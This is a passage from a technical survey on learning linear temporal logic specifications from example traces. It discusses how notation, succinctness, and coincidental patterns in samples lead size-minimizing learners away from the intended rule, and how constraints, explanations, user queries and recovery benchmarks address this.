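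Past operators never express anything that future operators cannot, if one compares the formulas at the first step of a trace. But Laroussinie and colleagues' theorem states that LTL with past operators can be exponentially more succinct than LTL. Their proof uses this property of the propositions p0, p1, ..., pn:

At every step where p1, ..., pn have the same values as at the first step, p0 also has the same value as at the first step.

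With past operators, the length of the formula grows in proportion to n, since each proposition needs only one comparison with the first step. Suppose a future-only formula φ is equivalent to it. Since φ depends only on the current and later steps, G φ applies the same condition starting from every step, so it requires any two steps that agree on p1, ..., pn to agree on p0 as well. An automaton that checks this must store the value of p0 for each of the 2^n combinations that may have occurred, which takes at least on the order of 2^(2^n) states. A formula of size s translates into an automaton with a number of states exponential in s, so φ must have size at least on the order of 2^n. Its size is still exponential if repeated subformulas are counted only once, because φ needs exponentially many distinct ones. Laroussinie and colleagues also study an operator N, "forget everything before now",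 and prove that adding it can make some formulas exponentially shorter again.

That theorem is about infinite traces. For finite traces, *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) compares finite-trace LTL with a language that has only past operators and reads the trace from its last step. Each can be exponentially more succinct than the other. For example, "the run later returns to the configuration it started in" has a short formula in the past-only language but needs an exponentially long one in finite-trace LTL, because a forward formula can look ahead to the last step but cannot look back at the first. The reverse holds for "the run was already once in the configuration it ended in". Formula size is therefore not a neutral measure of simplicity in either language.

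These theorems compare formulas that agree on every trace. A much shorter formula may fit a particular finite sample, so a learner without past operators is more likely to return a shorter formula for a different rule than an enormous formula for the same rule.

### Regular expressions

A result by Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, applies directly to samples. The Property Specification Language (PSL) is an industrial standard that extends LTL with regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "any number of repetitions of p followed by p". For each n, their sample has two infinite traces:

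- positive: p holds for 2n + 1 steps, fails once, then holds forever
- negative: p holds for 2n steps, fails once, then holds forever

A PSL formula with five distinct parts fits all these samples. It requires p to hold at the next step whenever p has held for an even number of steps from the start. By contrast, the smallest LTL formulas that fit have 2n + 1 nodes. One example is "p at step 2n + 1".

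With n = 1, this LTL formula is X X p, the same answer as in the opening example. From n = 3 onward, the PSL formula about odd and even numbers is shorter than the one about a fixed step. If p holds for eight steps and then fails, the fixed-step formula "p at step seven" accepts the run and the PSL formula rejects it. Yet a person who labeled the traces for n = 3 may have meant that p should hold for a long time, which neither formula expresses. PSL's richer syntax has changed which coincidental pattern has the shorter formula. Roy and colleagues argue that PSL formulas are often easier to interpret, which is a separate advantage.

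Combining regular expressions with past operators shortens formulas even more. *On Regular Temporal Logics with Past* shows that logics with both can be doubly exponentially more succinct than LTL for properties that LTL can express.

### Formulas and automata

Several methods in the previous section searched for automata, whose size is measured in states. For each rule, the table compares the number of nodes in a formula with the number of states in the smallest DFA, ignoring the empty trace.

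| Rule | LTL formula | Nodes | DFA states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always p | G p | 2 | 2 |
| p at the third step | X X p | 3 | 5 |
| Hazard rule, strong reading | (not h) U g | 4 | 3 |
| Hazard rule, weak reading | (F h) implies ((not h) U g) | 7 | 3 |
| p at every second step | none | none | 3 |

An automaton needs many states to count steps. For X X p, it needs three to reach the third step and two more to record whether p held there. In the opening example, a learner that minimizes states would therefore reject X X p whatever the basic operators of LTL are. But it would face a new tie, because "p at the last step" also takes two states and fits both traces. The automata for the two readings of the hazard rule have the same states and transitions, and differ only in whether they accept a run that is still waiting.

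Translating between LTL formulas and automata can make either representation much larger. Some formulas need automata with doubly exponentially many states, as an earlier section explained. In the other direction, LTL can express only the rules of counter-free automata, which do not count modulo any number. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) cites a 1999 result by Wilke that a counter-free DFA with n states and an alphabet of m letters has an equivalent LTL formula of length at most m × 2^(2^(O(n ln n))). For deterministic automata on infinite traces, *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a triply exponential upper bound, the first with a fixed number of exponentials. These are upper bounds, and many small automata have short formulas, but there is no general reason to expect the smallest automaton and the smallest formula for a sample to express the same rule.

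### How far ahead a monitor must look

Minimizing size alone can be a poor choice, because a monitor that checks a running system may have to wait before it can tell whether a formula holds. This delay depends on how far into the future the formula looks. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2024) limits this distance, called future-reach. Its formulas have time intervals on their temporal operators, so F[0,3] q means "q within three seconds". A proposition has future-reach 0, "and" and "or" take the larger future-reach of their two parts, and F[a,b] and G[a,b] add b to the future-reach of the formula they apply to. The learner returns a smallest formula whose future-reach is at most a chosen limit K. The formula must hold at every moment of each positive run and fail at some moment of each negative one.

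In their example, p means that there is no obstacle within an unsafe distance of a vehicle and q means that the vehicle brakes. The smallest formula that separates four short runs is F[0,3] q, "the vehicle brakes within the next three seconds". It has size 2 and requires the vehicle to keep braking even on an empty road. With a limit of one second, the learner can return

(not p) implies F[0,1] q

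which means that the vehicle brakes within a second if an obstacle is too close. This has size 5 and is much nearer to what a designer would want. Raha and colleagues introduced the limit to make monitoring faster, so the better rule is a fortunate side effect in this example. Too low a limit can also leave no solution, because a formula with future-reach K cannot tell apart two runs that look the same for K seconds.

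Another unstated choice in the example is to leave the interval out of a formula's size. F[0,1] q and F[0,3] q therefore have the same size, as would the same formula with a deadline of 2.718 seconds.

### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) in bits of the shortest program that prints a string x, might seem to offer a measure that does not depend on notation. Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin independently found the invariance theorem, which *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) states for two universal programming languages A and B. There is a constant c such that, for every string x,

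|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| < c

The proof relies on interpreters. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a universal machine as one that reads a description of any other machine and an input, then does what that machine would do. So putting an interpreter for B in front of the shortest program in B turns it into a program in A. The interpreter's length does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, so c only has to exceed the length of the longer interpreter.

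LTL formulas have no such constant. A program can define an operation once and reuse it, but an LTL formula cannot define G and must spell it out at every use. The exponential gaps above also rule out any fixed limit on the difference in size.

The theorem would apply if we measured each formula by the length of the shortest program that prints it, but the constant c would be too large for the result to be useful. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that estimates from reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. In the ten-symbol code from the previous section, a node takes 3.32 bits, so formulas of 2 to 10 nodes take between 7 and 33 bits. If c is 100 bits, changing the language could lengthen the shorter of two descriptions by almost 100 bits and shorten the other by almost 100. The theorem therefore guarantees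 the same ranking only if the two differ by at least about 200 bits, or 60 nodes, so it doesn't determine whether G p is simpler than X X p.

The constant can also favour any chosen answer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* describes a universal language identical to an ordinary one except that one very short program produces a particular long string. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, since any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains how this is compatible with the theorem. For two fixed machines, the difference per symbol disappears as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed before the machines are chosen, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case applies to a person with a few example traces.

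*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the approach, concedes that for a short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. It proposes putting existing knowledge in front of the data, in the extreme case all of science, so that the whole string is long and the choice of machine matters little. For a temporal learner, this would mean supplying earlier specifications, manuals or facts about the robot along with the traces. That seems sensible, but the result would then depend mostly on the added knowledge.

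### Li, Tromp and Vitányi's version of Occam's razor

The original Occam theorem depends on notation because it requires the output to be short in the learner's notation. In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi replace this condition with one about K(output | target), the length of the shortest program that prints the output given the target as input. The output may be long if it is easy to describe to someone who already knows the target.

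The learner does not know the target, but the proof does not need it to. For a fixed target, the counting argument only has to consider the fewer than 2^(B+1) outputs with a description of at most B bits. For a deterministic learner whose outputs always satisfy this limit, the number of random examples needed for error e with probability 1 − d is at most

(2/e) × max( ln(1/d), B ln 2 )

Li and colleagues apply this to rules that join propositions and negated propositions with "and". The standard algorithm starts with every proposition and its negation, and deletes those that a positive example contradicts. Its answer is long because it contains everything in the target and possibly some extra conditions. Suppose there are 100 propositions and the target mentions 90 of them. Given the target, describing the algorithm's answer only requires specifying whether each of the other 10 appears plainly,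 appears negated or is absent. That takes 16 bits, leaving aside a constant, so for e = 0.1 and d = 0.05 the bound is 222 examples. Describing the whole rule without the target would take 159 bits and give a bound of about 2,200.

David Haussler's greedy algorithm looks for a shorter rule, and researchers commonly believed that it needed fewer examples. Li and colleagues' bound favours the standard algorithm whenever the target mentions a large enough share of the propositions. They also apply their condition to reconstructing a DNA sequence of three billion letters from 500-letter fragments, where it requires about one-seventh as many fragments as the older theorem.

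Li and colleagues call their condition representation-independent and "an absolute and objective notion". This is true of the theorem's form, since rewriting the output in a longer notation no longer weakens the guarantee. But the number of examples needed still depends on the representation through the additive constant in B. At e = 0.1, each bit of B adds about 14 examples, so a constant of 100 bits adds nearly 1,400.

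The theorem also does not determine which formula to return. No learner can check the condition on a particular sample, because that would require knowing the target. The theorem applies equally to a learner that returns "always p" and one that returns "p at the third step", if both descriptions are short given the target. So changing the syntax has fairly little effect on the guarantee about prediction, at least for large samples, but it can change which of two inequivalent formulas a learner returns when both fit the same few traces.

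### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this difficulty in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for the next emerald.

Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "grue" has the more complicated definition, because it means green if already observed and blue if not. But in a language with basic words for "grue" and "bleen", which means blue if already observed and green if not, "green" has to be defined as "grue if already observed and bleen if not". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same point about programs, whose simplicity depends on which operations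 the language takes as primitive. On a "gruesome" universal machine, a string of zeros that later switches to ones is simpler than a string that contains only zeros.

A temporal learner can face this problem. Let "late" be a proposition that holds from step four onwards, and let q have the same truth value as p for the first three steps and the opposite value afterwards. If every trace in the sample has at most three steps, p and q never differ, so G p fits the sample exactly when G q does. If the log records p and "late", G p has size 2, while G q is written as G(p iff not late), which has size 5. If the log records q and "late" instead, the sizes are reversed. A longer trace would separate these two rules, but the same problem could arise with a proposition that switches at a later step.

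One reply is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth examines this reply for Solomonoff prediction, a method that gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs. Predictions from different universal machines converge, in a sense that Neth makes precise, but no computer can carry out the method exactly. Computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Neth concludes that a defender of the method must give up either convergence or usable predictions. Sterkenburg also questions the method's link to Occam's razor. These predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and Sterkenburg sees no clear role for simplicity in that explanation.

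LTL learners avoid Neth's dilemma because a computer can list formulas by size in any finite syntax, and the convergence proof covers all such lists. But the learner that uses G and the one without it can still infer different tasks until they receive the decisive traces, and a person who gives a robot two or three examples needs an answer before then.

Goodman replied that we should prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". He called this entrenchment. W. V. Quine argued instead that "green" picks out a natural kind, and that evolution has given us a sense of similarity that roughly follows such kinds. Both philosophers accepted that the form of the hypotheses cannot settle the question, and looked for the answer in the history of the words or in the world.

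A practical counterpart to entrenchment for temporal formulas is to count how often each symbol occurs in specifications that engineers have already written, and give common symbols shorter codewords. If G and p each made up a quarter of the symbols and X one in 32, then G p would take 4 bits and X X p would take 12. Experiments would have to test whether such weights match what people find simple. The weights describe how people wrote rules for other systems, so they favour the intended rule only if it resembles those earlier ones. Users can also limit the syntax themselves.

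## Cases in which a short formula captures an accident of the examples

A learner can return the wrong formula even when its operators and propositions suit the task. This often happens because a pattern that is not part of the intended task happens to hold in the examples. If that pattern has a shorter formula than the task, a learner that prefers small formulas will choose it over the task's formula.

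### The robot that must not get stuck

In the robot example from Zhang and colleagues in the first section, the good run is A, B, B and so on forever, and the bad run is B, R, R and so on forever. The developer wants to rule out a robot that gets stuck in the dangerous region R. On the infinite traces used here, that rule is GF(not R), which means "the robot is outside R again and again" and has 4 nodes.

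A learner that minimizes size would return the single proposition A, meaning "the robot starts in A", rather than the 5-node formula for "A first, then always B". The developer might notice this and keep adding traces.

| Traces added | Smallest consistent formulas | Size |
|---|---|---|
| good A,B,B,... and bad B,R,R,... | A | 1 |
| good B,A,A,... and bad A,R,R,... | G(not R), X(not R) | 3 |
| good A,R,B,B,... | GF(not R), FG(not R), XF(not R), X X(not R) | 4 |
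| good A,B,R,A,B,R,... and bad A,B,R,R,R,... | GF(not R) | 4 |

The second pair of traces removes any link between the starting region and the label. "Never enter R" now ties with "not in R at step two" for smallest, and both are still smaller than the intended rule. Both reject a robot that is in R at step two, then leaves and never returns.

The developer decides whether such a robot is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also describe R as an area the robot should avoid. A developer who meant this would label the run A, R, B, B, ... as bad. "Never enter R" would then be the right rule, although it would still tie with "not in R at step two".

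If the developer labels that run as good, the intended formula becomes one of four tied for smallest. Of the other three, X X(not R) means that the robot is not in R at step three, XF(not R) means that it is outside R at some step from the second on, and FG(not R) means that from some point on it stays outside R. A patrol that passes through R on every round rules out FG(not R) and X X(not R), and a robot that gets stuck at step three rules out XF(not R). Isolating a four-node formula has taken seven traces, and choosing the last two required knowing the rival formulas.

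### The program that always starts in the same place

In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an analyst has a program but no specification for it. Two processes, numbered 0 and 1, share a resource that only one of them should use at a time. The part of the code that uses it is called the critical section. Each process repeats these steps:

1. start: do other work
2. flag: raise its own flag
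3. wait: wait until the other process's flag is down
4. crit: run the critical section
5. leave: lower its own flag

The proposition wait0 holds while process 0 is about to carry out step 3, and the other propositions work the same way. Given one good run, Neider and Gavran's learner, Flie, may return only start0, which means "process 0 is at its starting step". This formula is true of every run of the program and describes almost nothing about the program's behavior.

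The analyst wants an invariant, a condition that holds at every step, and so asks for a formula of the form G φ. A tool that fills gaps in a template may then return GF start0, "process 0 keeps coming back to its starting step". This has the right form but is not an invariant, because φ contains a temporal operator. The analyst therefore forbids temporal operators inside φ and asks for a formula that mentions crit0 and crit1 as much as possible. The learning tool by Zhang and colleagues, ATLAS, then finds

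G(not (crit0 and crit1))

which means that the two processes are never in the critical section together. This property is called mutual exclusion.

Formula size still matters here. One example is a run in which each process enters the critical section alone at some step. The only four-node invariants that mention both propositions join them with "and", "or" or "implies", and this run violates all of them. Every five-node invariant that mentions both propositions and fits the run is equivalent to mutual exclusion. So the smallest formula is a good choice once the analyst has named the form and the vocabulary.

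Zhang and colleagues also gave the program a deliberate flaw. Both processes can raise their flags and then deadlock, each waiting forever for the other. The analyst labels such a run as bad and asks for a formula of the form G(φ implies F ψ). A template tool may return G(wait0 implies F start0), which means "whenever process 0 waits, it later returns to its starting step". This formula excludes the deadlock, but Zhang and colleagues find it unintuitive because start comes before wait in the code. When they add the constraint that ψ must come later in the code than φ, ATLAS returns G(wait0 implies F crit0).

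Both formulas have five nodes, so their size gives no reason to prefer one. The new constraint also allows other formulas of that size, such as G(flag0 implies F crit0). Zhang and colleagues call the result a deadlock-free property, but it is stronger than deadlock freedom. If process 1 keeps entering the critical section while process 0 waits forever, there is no deadlock, yet the run violates the formula. An analyst who only wanted to rule out deadlocks would have to notice that the formula also rules out such runs.

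### When more traces help

Zhang and colleagues constructed these cases to illustrate a problem, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often they do, which is a question for the recovery experiments in the next section. They are useful for separating the causes, because more data cures some of them and not others. (The choice of operators, covered in the previous section, is a further cause.)

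**Fixed starting states.** More good runs of the program cannot rule out start0, since they all begin at that step. The deadlocked run also begins there, so adding it to the sample as a bad run eliminates start0 immediately. The next formula found may not be much better. If the deadlock comes before either process has entered its critical section, then F crit0, "process 0 enters its critical section at some point", has two nodes and separates that run from every good run in which process 0 enters it.

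Other limits on what can happen have a similar effect. Roy and Huang tested their learner in Taxi, a standard simulated world where a taxi must pick up a passenger before delivering one. The rules "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and later deliver" therefore agree on every possible run, and no amount of data from that world can distinguish them. This is harmless as long as the formula is used only in that world. But if an engineer reuses it where a passenger can already be in the taxi at the start, delivering that passenger satisfies the first rule and not the second.

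The robot example depends on infinite traces. On finite traces, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step, as explained in the first section. Only the empty trace, which Roy and Huang allow, separates them. More finite traces therefore cannot show whether the developer would accept a patrol that keeps passing through R. The difference between the formulas matters if someone passes the learned formula to a verification tool that assumes infinite runs.

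A recording can also stop before the robot does what the formula requires. Suppose a log ends after A, B, R because the recorder ran out of memory, and the developer labels it as good, knowing that the robot was about to leave. Read as a finite trace, this log violates GF(not R), so a learner that requires a perfect fit permanently rules out the intended formula. Longer logs make this less likely. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by writing each trace as a finite stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever, but this requires knowing how the run continues, and a finite log of B, R, R does not show whether the robot ever left.

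The end of a trace can be good evidence of the intended task if a person deliberately chose to stop there. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, assume that people stop a demonstration as soon as the task is done. Their system, LtlTalk, therefore treats every proper prefix of the demonstration as a negative example. They ran ten robot tasks five times each and recovered the target formula in 38 of the 50 runs, compared with 16 without these negative examples.

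A short formula can capture an accident of the examples when the traces differ in too many ways. In the first robot sample, the good run and the bad run are in different regions at every step. Any of these differences can separate them, and the shortest formula uses whichever is shortest to write. The wastebin robot from the first section failed the same way when "in the office at step five" fitted the sample.

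More traces help here, especially if they are nearly alike. Consider these three:

- good: A, B, R, A, R, A, R, A, ...
- good: A, B, R, B, B, B, ...
- bad: A, B, R, R, R, R, ...

All three runs begin A, B, R, so no formula about only the first three steps can distinguish them. In the syntax used above, the only smallest consistent formula is now GF(not R), up to equivalence. Three traces are enough to single it out, whereas the table needed seven, because the bad run differs from the good ones in little besides getting stuck.

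LtlTalk generates some negative examples itself. If a person demonstrates a robot picking up two items at once, LtlTalk adds a negative example in which the robot picks up only one, on the assumption that people do no more than the task requires.

A single demonstration can still mislead the system. One task was to get two items from different places in either order, but any demonstration has to get one of them first. Even when Gavran and colleagues allowed formulas large enough for the intended rule, the system returned "the first item, then the second". That formula had three nodes, while the intended one had five, partly because the system has a built-in operator for "before". With a second example, the system recovered the intended rule.

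If two formulas tie for smallest but are not equivalent, some trace separates them, so in principle more traces can always help. But the learner may return one formula without reporting the tie, and then the user has no reason to look for that trace. Breaking the tie is also not enough if all the tied formulas are wrong. If "never enter R" ties with "not in R at step two" and both are wrong, a trace that eliminates only one of them leaves the developer with the other.

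### Constraints on the form of the formula

A constraint lets the user supply knowledge that the traces do not contain. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a designer has a rule for a robotic arm, "reach the green region and never enter the red one", and now also wants the arm to visit the blue region. The designer labels new runs only by whether the arm reaches blue. "Reach blue at some point" fits these labels and has two nodes, so a learner that minimizes size would drop both old requirements. ATLAS instead keeps as much of the old formula as possible and minimizes size only after that, so it returns the old rule with "and reach blue" added.

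To test the tool, Zhang and colleagues generated 138 problems from their case studies and fixed a set of acceptable formulas for each. A tool solved a problem if it found one of these formulas within three minutes. Flie cannot take constraints, so it listed formulas consistent with the examples until it reached an acceptable one or ran out of time. The third tool, LTLSketcher, received the closest template it could express and had one attempt.

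| Problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes (mutual exclusion and deadlock) | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Extending the robotic arm's rule | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Weakening a safety rule | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

These figures are good evidence that ATLAS finds formulas satisfying a given constraint much faster than a tool that has to list everything. They are weaker evidence that constraints lead people to the right rule, because the researchers who wrote the constraints already knew the acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of use cases may favour their tool, and that people without training in logic would find the constraints hard to write.

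The robot example shows how hard it can be to choose a constraint without knowing the answer. For the original two traces, Zhang and colleagues suggest requiring the formula to mention R. This eliminates the proposition A but still allows "the robot starts in A or in R", which fits both traces, has only three nodes, and accepts a robot that starts in the dangerous region and stays there. Their other suggestion is to require the form G φ. With both constraints, the smallest formula is "never enter R", which is sensible but stricter than the rule the developer wanted, GF(not R). Getting that rule from two traces takes a constraint that comes close to stating it.

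Constraints also work well when the user looks at more than one result. In one of the bad runs in the voting machine study, a voter leaves before confirming the vote, and a corrupt official then goes back, selects another candidate and confirms. This run differs from an honest one in several ways. Zhang and colleagues asked for invariants and listed the solutions in order of size. One was "whenever someone selects a candidate, the voter is in the booth", and another concerned when an official may be in the booth, a requirement that experts had previously left unstated. A learner that stopped at its first answer would have missed one of these two invariants.

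### Explanations in plain language

A person who cannot write a logical constraint may still be able to explain the rule in a sentence. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* that such explanations are a better way to choose among competing formulas than Occam's razor. They point out that people and learners can interpret the same trace differently. The short description of q p q p q p p p p p is that it ends with p, but a designer may see a system that has settled into p permanently.

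Gupta and colleagues' tool, Janaka, gives the traces and the explanation to a language model, which proposes several formulas. Janaka scores each formula by how well it fits the traces. If none scores well enough, it cuts parts out of the best ones and uses a solver to fill the gaps. They tried this with ChatGPT 4.0 on 17 case studies. They judged that 16 of the final formulas expressed the intent of the original, and that Janaka had improved on the language model's formula in 12 cases.

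They also removed each source of information in turn. With traces but no explanation, the language model produced almost nothing useful. With the explanation but no traces, its formulas were worse in 10 cases and equally good in 3. The solver found nothing useful within its time limit when it had only the traces and an empty template. The explanation therefore contributed much that the traces did not.

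There are two reasons for caution. Gupta and colleagues started from known formulas and wrote each explanation to match, so many of them read like translations of the formula into English. A person with only a rough idea of the rule would write something vaguer. They also graded the results by hand, which can hide real differences. One explanation was that a user who logs in remains logged in until they log out or the session expires. The original formula was

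G(login implies X(active U (expired or logout)))

and Janaka returned

G(login implies G(active U (expired or logout)))

which received 4.25 points out of 5. But the second G extends the requirement to every later step. If a user logs in, uses the app, logs out and is then away for a step, the run satisfies the original formula and violates the learned one.

These results come from a language model that is now old, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems translate explanations. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues later combined descriptions with demonstrations to learn automata, and found that the descriptions significantly reduced the data needed. Even with better translation, the explanation itself may be incomplete or wrong.

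Roy and Huang measured that risk by giving their learner wrong hints. When the learner used the hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still identified every target, as long as it eventually compared all the candidates. When it used them to restrict the search, it identified the target in only 54% to 74% of runs. It is therefore safer to use an explanation to order the candidates than to rule any out.

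### Questions to the user

Many of the failures above come from a missing trace that the user would have labelled correctly if asked. A system can find such traces by searching for one on which two formulas that fit the sample disagree. In the robot example, it could compare "starts in A" with "never enters R" and ask the developer to accept or reject a trace in which the robot starts in B and never enters R.

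LtlTalk works this way. In the main example of Gavran and colleagues, a user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and demonstrates it once, in a grid with wet and dry tiles. The system uses the words to guide its search and produces several candidates:

- pick up one red item there
- pick up one item of any colour there
- pick up every red item there
- cross a wet tile before picking up every red item there

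It then shows the robot picking up a green item at that place. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second candidate. Next it shows the robot picking up one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts, which eliminates the last two candidates. The wet tile was an accident of the demonstration, and the user did not have to notice it.

In the experiment with ten tasks, the target formula ranked first in 15 of the 50 runs before the system asked any questions. After an average of 2.4 questions, the system recovered it in the 38 runs mentioned above. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose target was larger than the size limit. The questions were much less effective without the user's description, and the system then recovered the target in only 9 runs. This is because the system considers only five candidates at a time, and an answer cannot lead it to a formula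 outside those five. For the same reason, questions did not help with the task with two items in either order.

Roy and Huang remove this limit by keeping every consistent formula up to a given size, which in some runs meant enumerating more than five million formulas. In one of their examples, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. At one point the learner's best candidate formula requires that a delivery follow every pickup. The learner then presents the user with a run that has two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects it, which reveals that the robot must deliver the first object before picking up the second, a requirement the earlier examples had not tested.

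Their learner identified all 36 targets when it compared every rival. It began with ten labelled traces and needed an average of 6.2 more when it could query any trace, or 2.5 more when it could query only runs that were possible in a simulated world. In that world, it could not distinguish the target from formulas that agree with it on every possible run, so the problem in the Taxi example remains.

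The labels came from a program that knew the target formula, and the learner knew the target's size to within one node. A person shown an unusual run may hesitate, misread it or change their mind about the rule. Roy and Huang leave tests with human users and with mistaken labels to future work.

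## Experiments that test recovery of a known rule

Roy and Huang could report that their learner identified all 36 targets because they had chosen the targets themselves. Most experiments on LTL learners work this way. The experimenter picks a target formula, generates traces, labels each by checking it against the target, and gives the learner only the labelled traces. The experimenter can then compare the learner's formula with the target. This design can test whether the learned formula predicts labels correctly and whether it is equivalent to the target, but not whether the target is what a person meant.

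### Ways to score the result

Logical equivalence between the learned formula and the target is closer to what people mean by recovery than an exact text match, the strictest score, which treats "G(not h)" and "not F h" as different even though they express the same rule. Software checks equivalence by searching for a trace that satisfies exactly one of the two formulas. This check is PSPACE-complete, so it can take very long for large formulas, but it is usually quick for formulas of about ten nodes.

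A weaker score is accuracy on new traces, which can be high without equivalence. Suppose the target is

F g implies ((not h) U g)

which means that if the robot ever reaches the goal, it stays out of the hazard until then. This has 7 nodes. The 4-node formula (not h) U g disagrees with it only on traces that never reach the goal. If each proposition is true at each step with probability one half, a trace of ten steps never reaches the goal with probability 1/1,024, so the shorter formula is 99.9% accurate.

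Many papers report only the two remaining common scores, size and running time, neither of which involves the target. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues, 2023) cites Occam's razor for the view that the shortest explanation is the most likely to be correct and to extend to further examples. But it compares its exhaustive search with two earlier tools only on speed. The search was about 100,000 times faster than the satisfiability-based tool.

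Comparing tools by running time is reasonable when they all guarantee a smallest consistent formula, because they then differ mainly in how long they take. But running time doesn't measure whether a tool recovers the target, and formula size can be misleading. A learned formula that is smaller than the smallest formula equivalent to the target cannot be equivalent to the target, yet a benchmark that rewards small outputs counts it as a success.

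### Neider and Gavran's random traces

Neider and Gavran set the model for later work with an experiment in their 2018 paper. They took common LTL patterns, such as "p never happens" and "q does not happen before p", and generated 192 samples of about 5 to 500 random traces. They also added one proposition unrelated to the target to see whether the learner would ignore it.

Their exact learner often ran out of time on samples of more than about 200 traces. They therefore built a second one, which runs the exact learner on small subsets of the sample and then joins the resulting formulas into a decision tree. The tree asks whether a trace satisfies one formula, then perhaps another, until it reaches a label. With subsets of ten positive and ten negative traces, the average tree had only 1.2 nodes. In at least four cases out of five, then, a single formula learned from at most 20 traces classified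 the whole sample correctly. (This leaves aside eight samples on which the method timed out, and the smallest samples had fewer than 20 traces to begin with.)

Neider and Gavran noticed that the tree often contained the target formula itself. They concluded that small subsets may be enough to characterize these samples completely. This is encouraging, but they do not report how many targets they recovered.

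The rule in the previous subsection is one of their patterns. A smallest-formula learner cannot return the 7-node target unless the sample contains a trace that never reaches the goal, because the smaller formula (not h) U g fits every other trace. With purely random traces of ten steps, a sample of 50 lacks such a trace 95% of the time, and a sample of 500, about the largest they used, still lacks one 61% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 1% would take nearly 5,000 traces. The condition the learner drops matters in practice because the two formulas disagree about every robot that fails to arrive.

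### Fifteen thousand tasks without a recovery score

Bathie and colleagues assembled a far larger benchmark for the Bolt learner, with 15,595 tasks in ten families. The tasks have 5, 20 or 100 traces of each label, and the traces are 16, 32 or 64 steps long. For most families, they translated a formula into an automaton and sampled runs that the automaton accepts or rejects. This avoids relying on purely random traces, which hardly ever satisfy a rule like "always p".

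A tool solved a task if it returned any consistent formula within 60 seconds. Bolt solved 14,374 tasks, and Scarlet, the best earlier tool for ordinary processors, solved 11,468. Bathie and colleagues also divided the size of each output by the size of the shortest formula that any tested tool found. This ratio averaged 1.01 for Bolt and 1.15 for Scarlet.

The ratio compares tools with each other, so it does not show whether their outputs are smaller than the targets. A rough count suggests that many should be. Ten traces can be labelled in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. With three propositions and the eight operators used earlier, there are 5,811 syntax trees of up to five nodes. If each tree labelled the traces at random, five or six would fit the sample on average. The table gives the size at which the trees first outnumber the possible labellings.

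| Positive and negative traces | Possible labellings | Size at which chance fits become likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1,024 | 5 nodes |
| 20 and 20 | about 10^12 | 14 nodes |
| 100 and 100 | about 10^60 | about 60 nodes |

Real formulas do not label traces at random, and many trees express the same rule, so formulas that fit the examples by chance probably first appear at somewhat larger sizes than a coin-toss model predicts. Still, when a task has five traces of each label and a 15-node target, the smallest consistent formula is unlikely to be the target. On such a task, improving the search for small formulas takes the learner further from the target.

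The Hamming family has hardly any rule to recover, because each task has a single positive trace and the negative traces are copies of it with a few bits changed. The tasks are still a demanding test of search, and Bolt solved 304 of the 500. For the families that start from a formula, the benchmark already has the data needed to test recovery. Someone could check whether each output is equivalent to the formula that generated the traces, and measure how the recovery rate changes from 5 traces to 100.

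### Corrupted traces

Fahim and colleagues do print the target beside each learned formula. Their experiments ask what happens when sensors record some propositions wrongly. They generated traces from a known formula, altered one proposition within a chosen stretch of each trace, and ran three learners on the result:

- a version of Flie that may mislabel some traces
- the same tool with an added requirement that the formula mention certain propositions
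- their own robust learner, which also has this requirement and considers traces similar to the recorded ones

Four of the ten cases concern an air conditioner. The target is G((hot and occupied) implies X AC), which means whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of these cases, the robust learner returned G(AC implies occupied), which means the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the direction of the rule. Neither formula implies the other. If the room is hot and occupied but the air conditioning never turns on, the run satisfies the learned formula and violates the target.

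The other six cases use standard patterns.

| Target | Nodes | Robust learner's formula | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(q implies G p) | 5 | G(q implies p) | 4 |
| F q implies ((not p) U q) | 7 | (not p) U q | 4 |
| G(not p) | 3 | not p | 2 |
| (G(not p)) or F(p and F q) | 9 | (q implies p) U p | 5 |
| F p | 2 | p | 1 |
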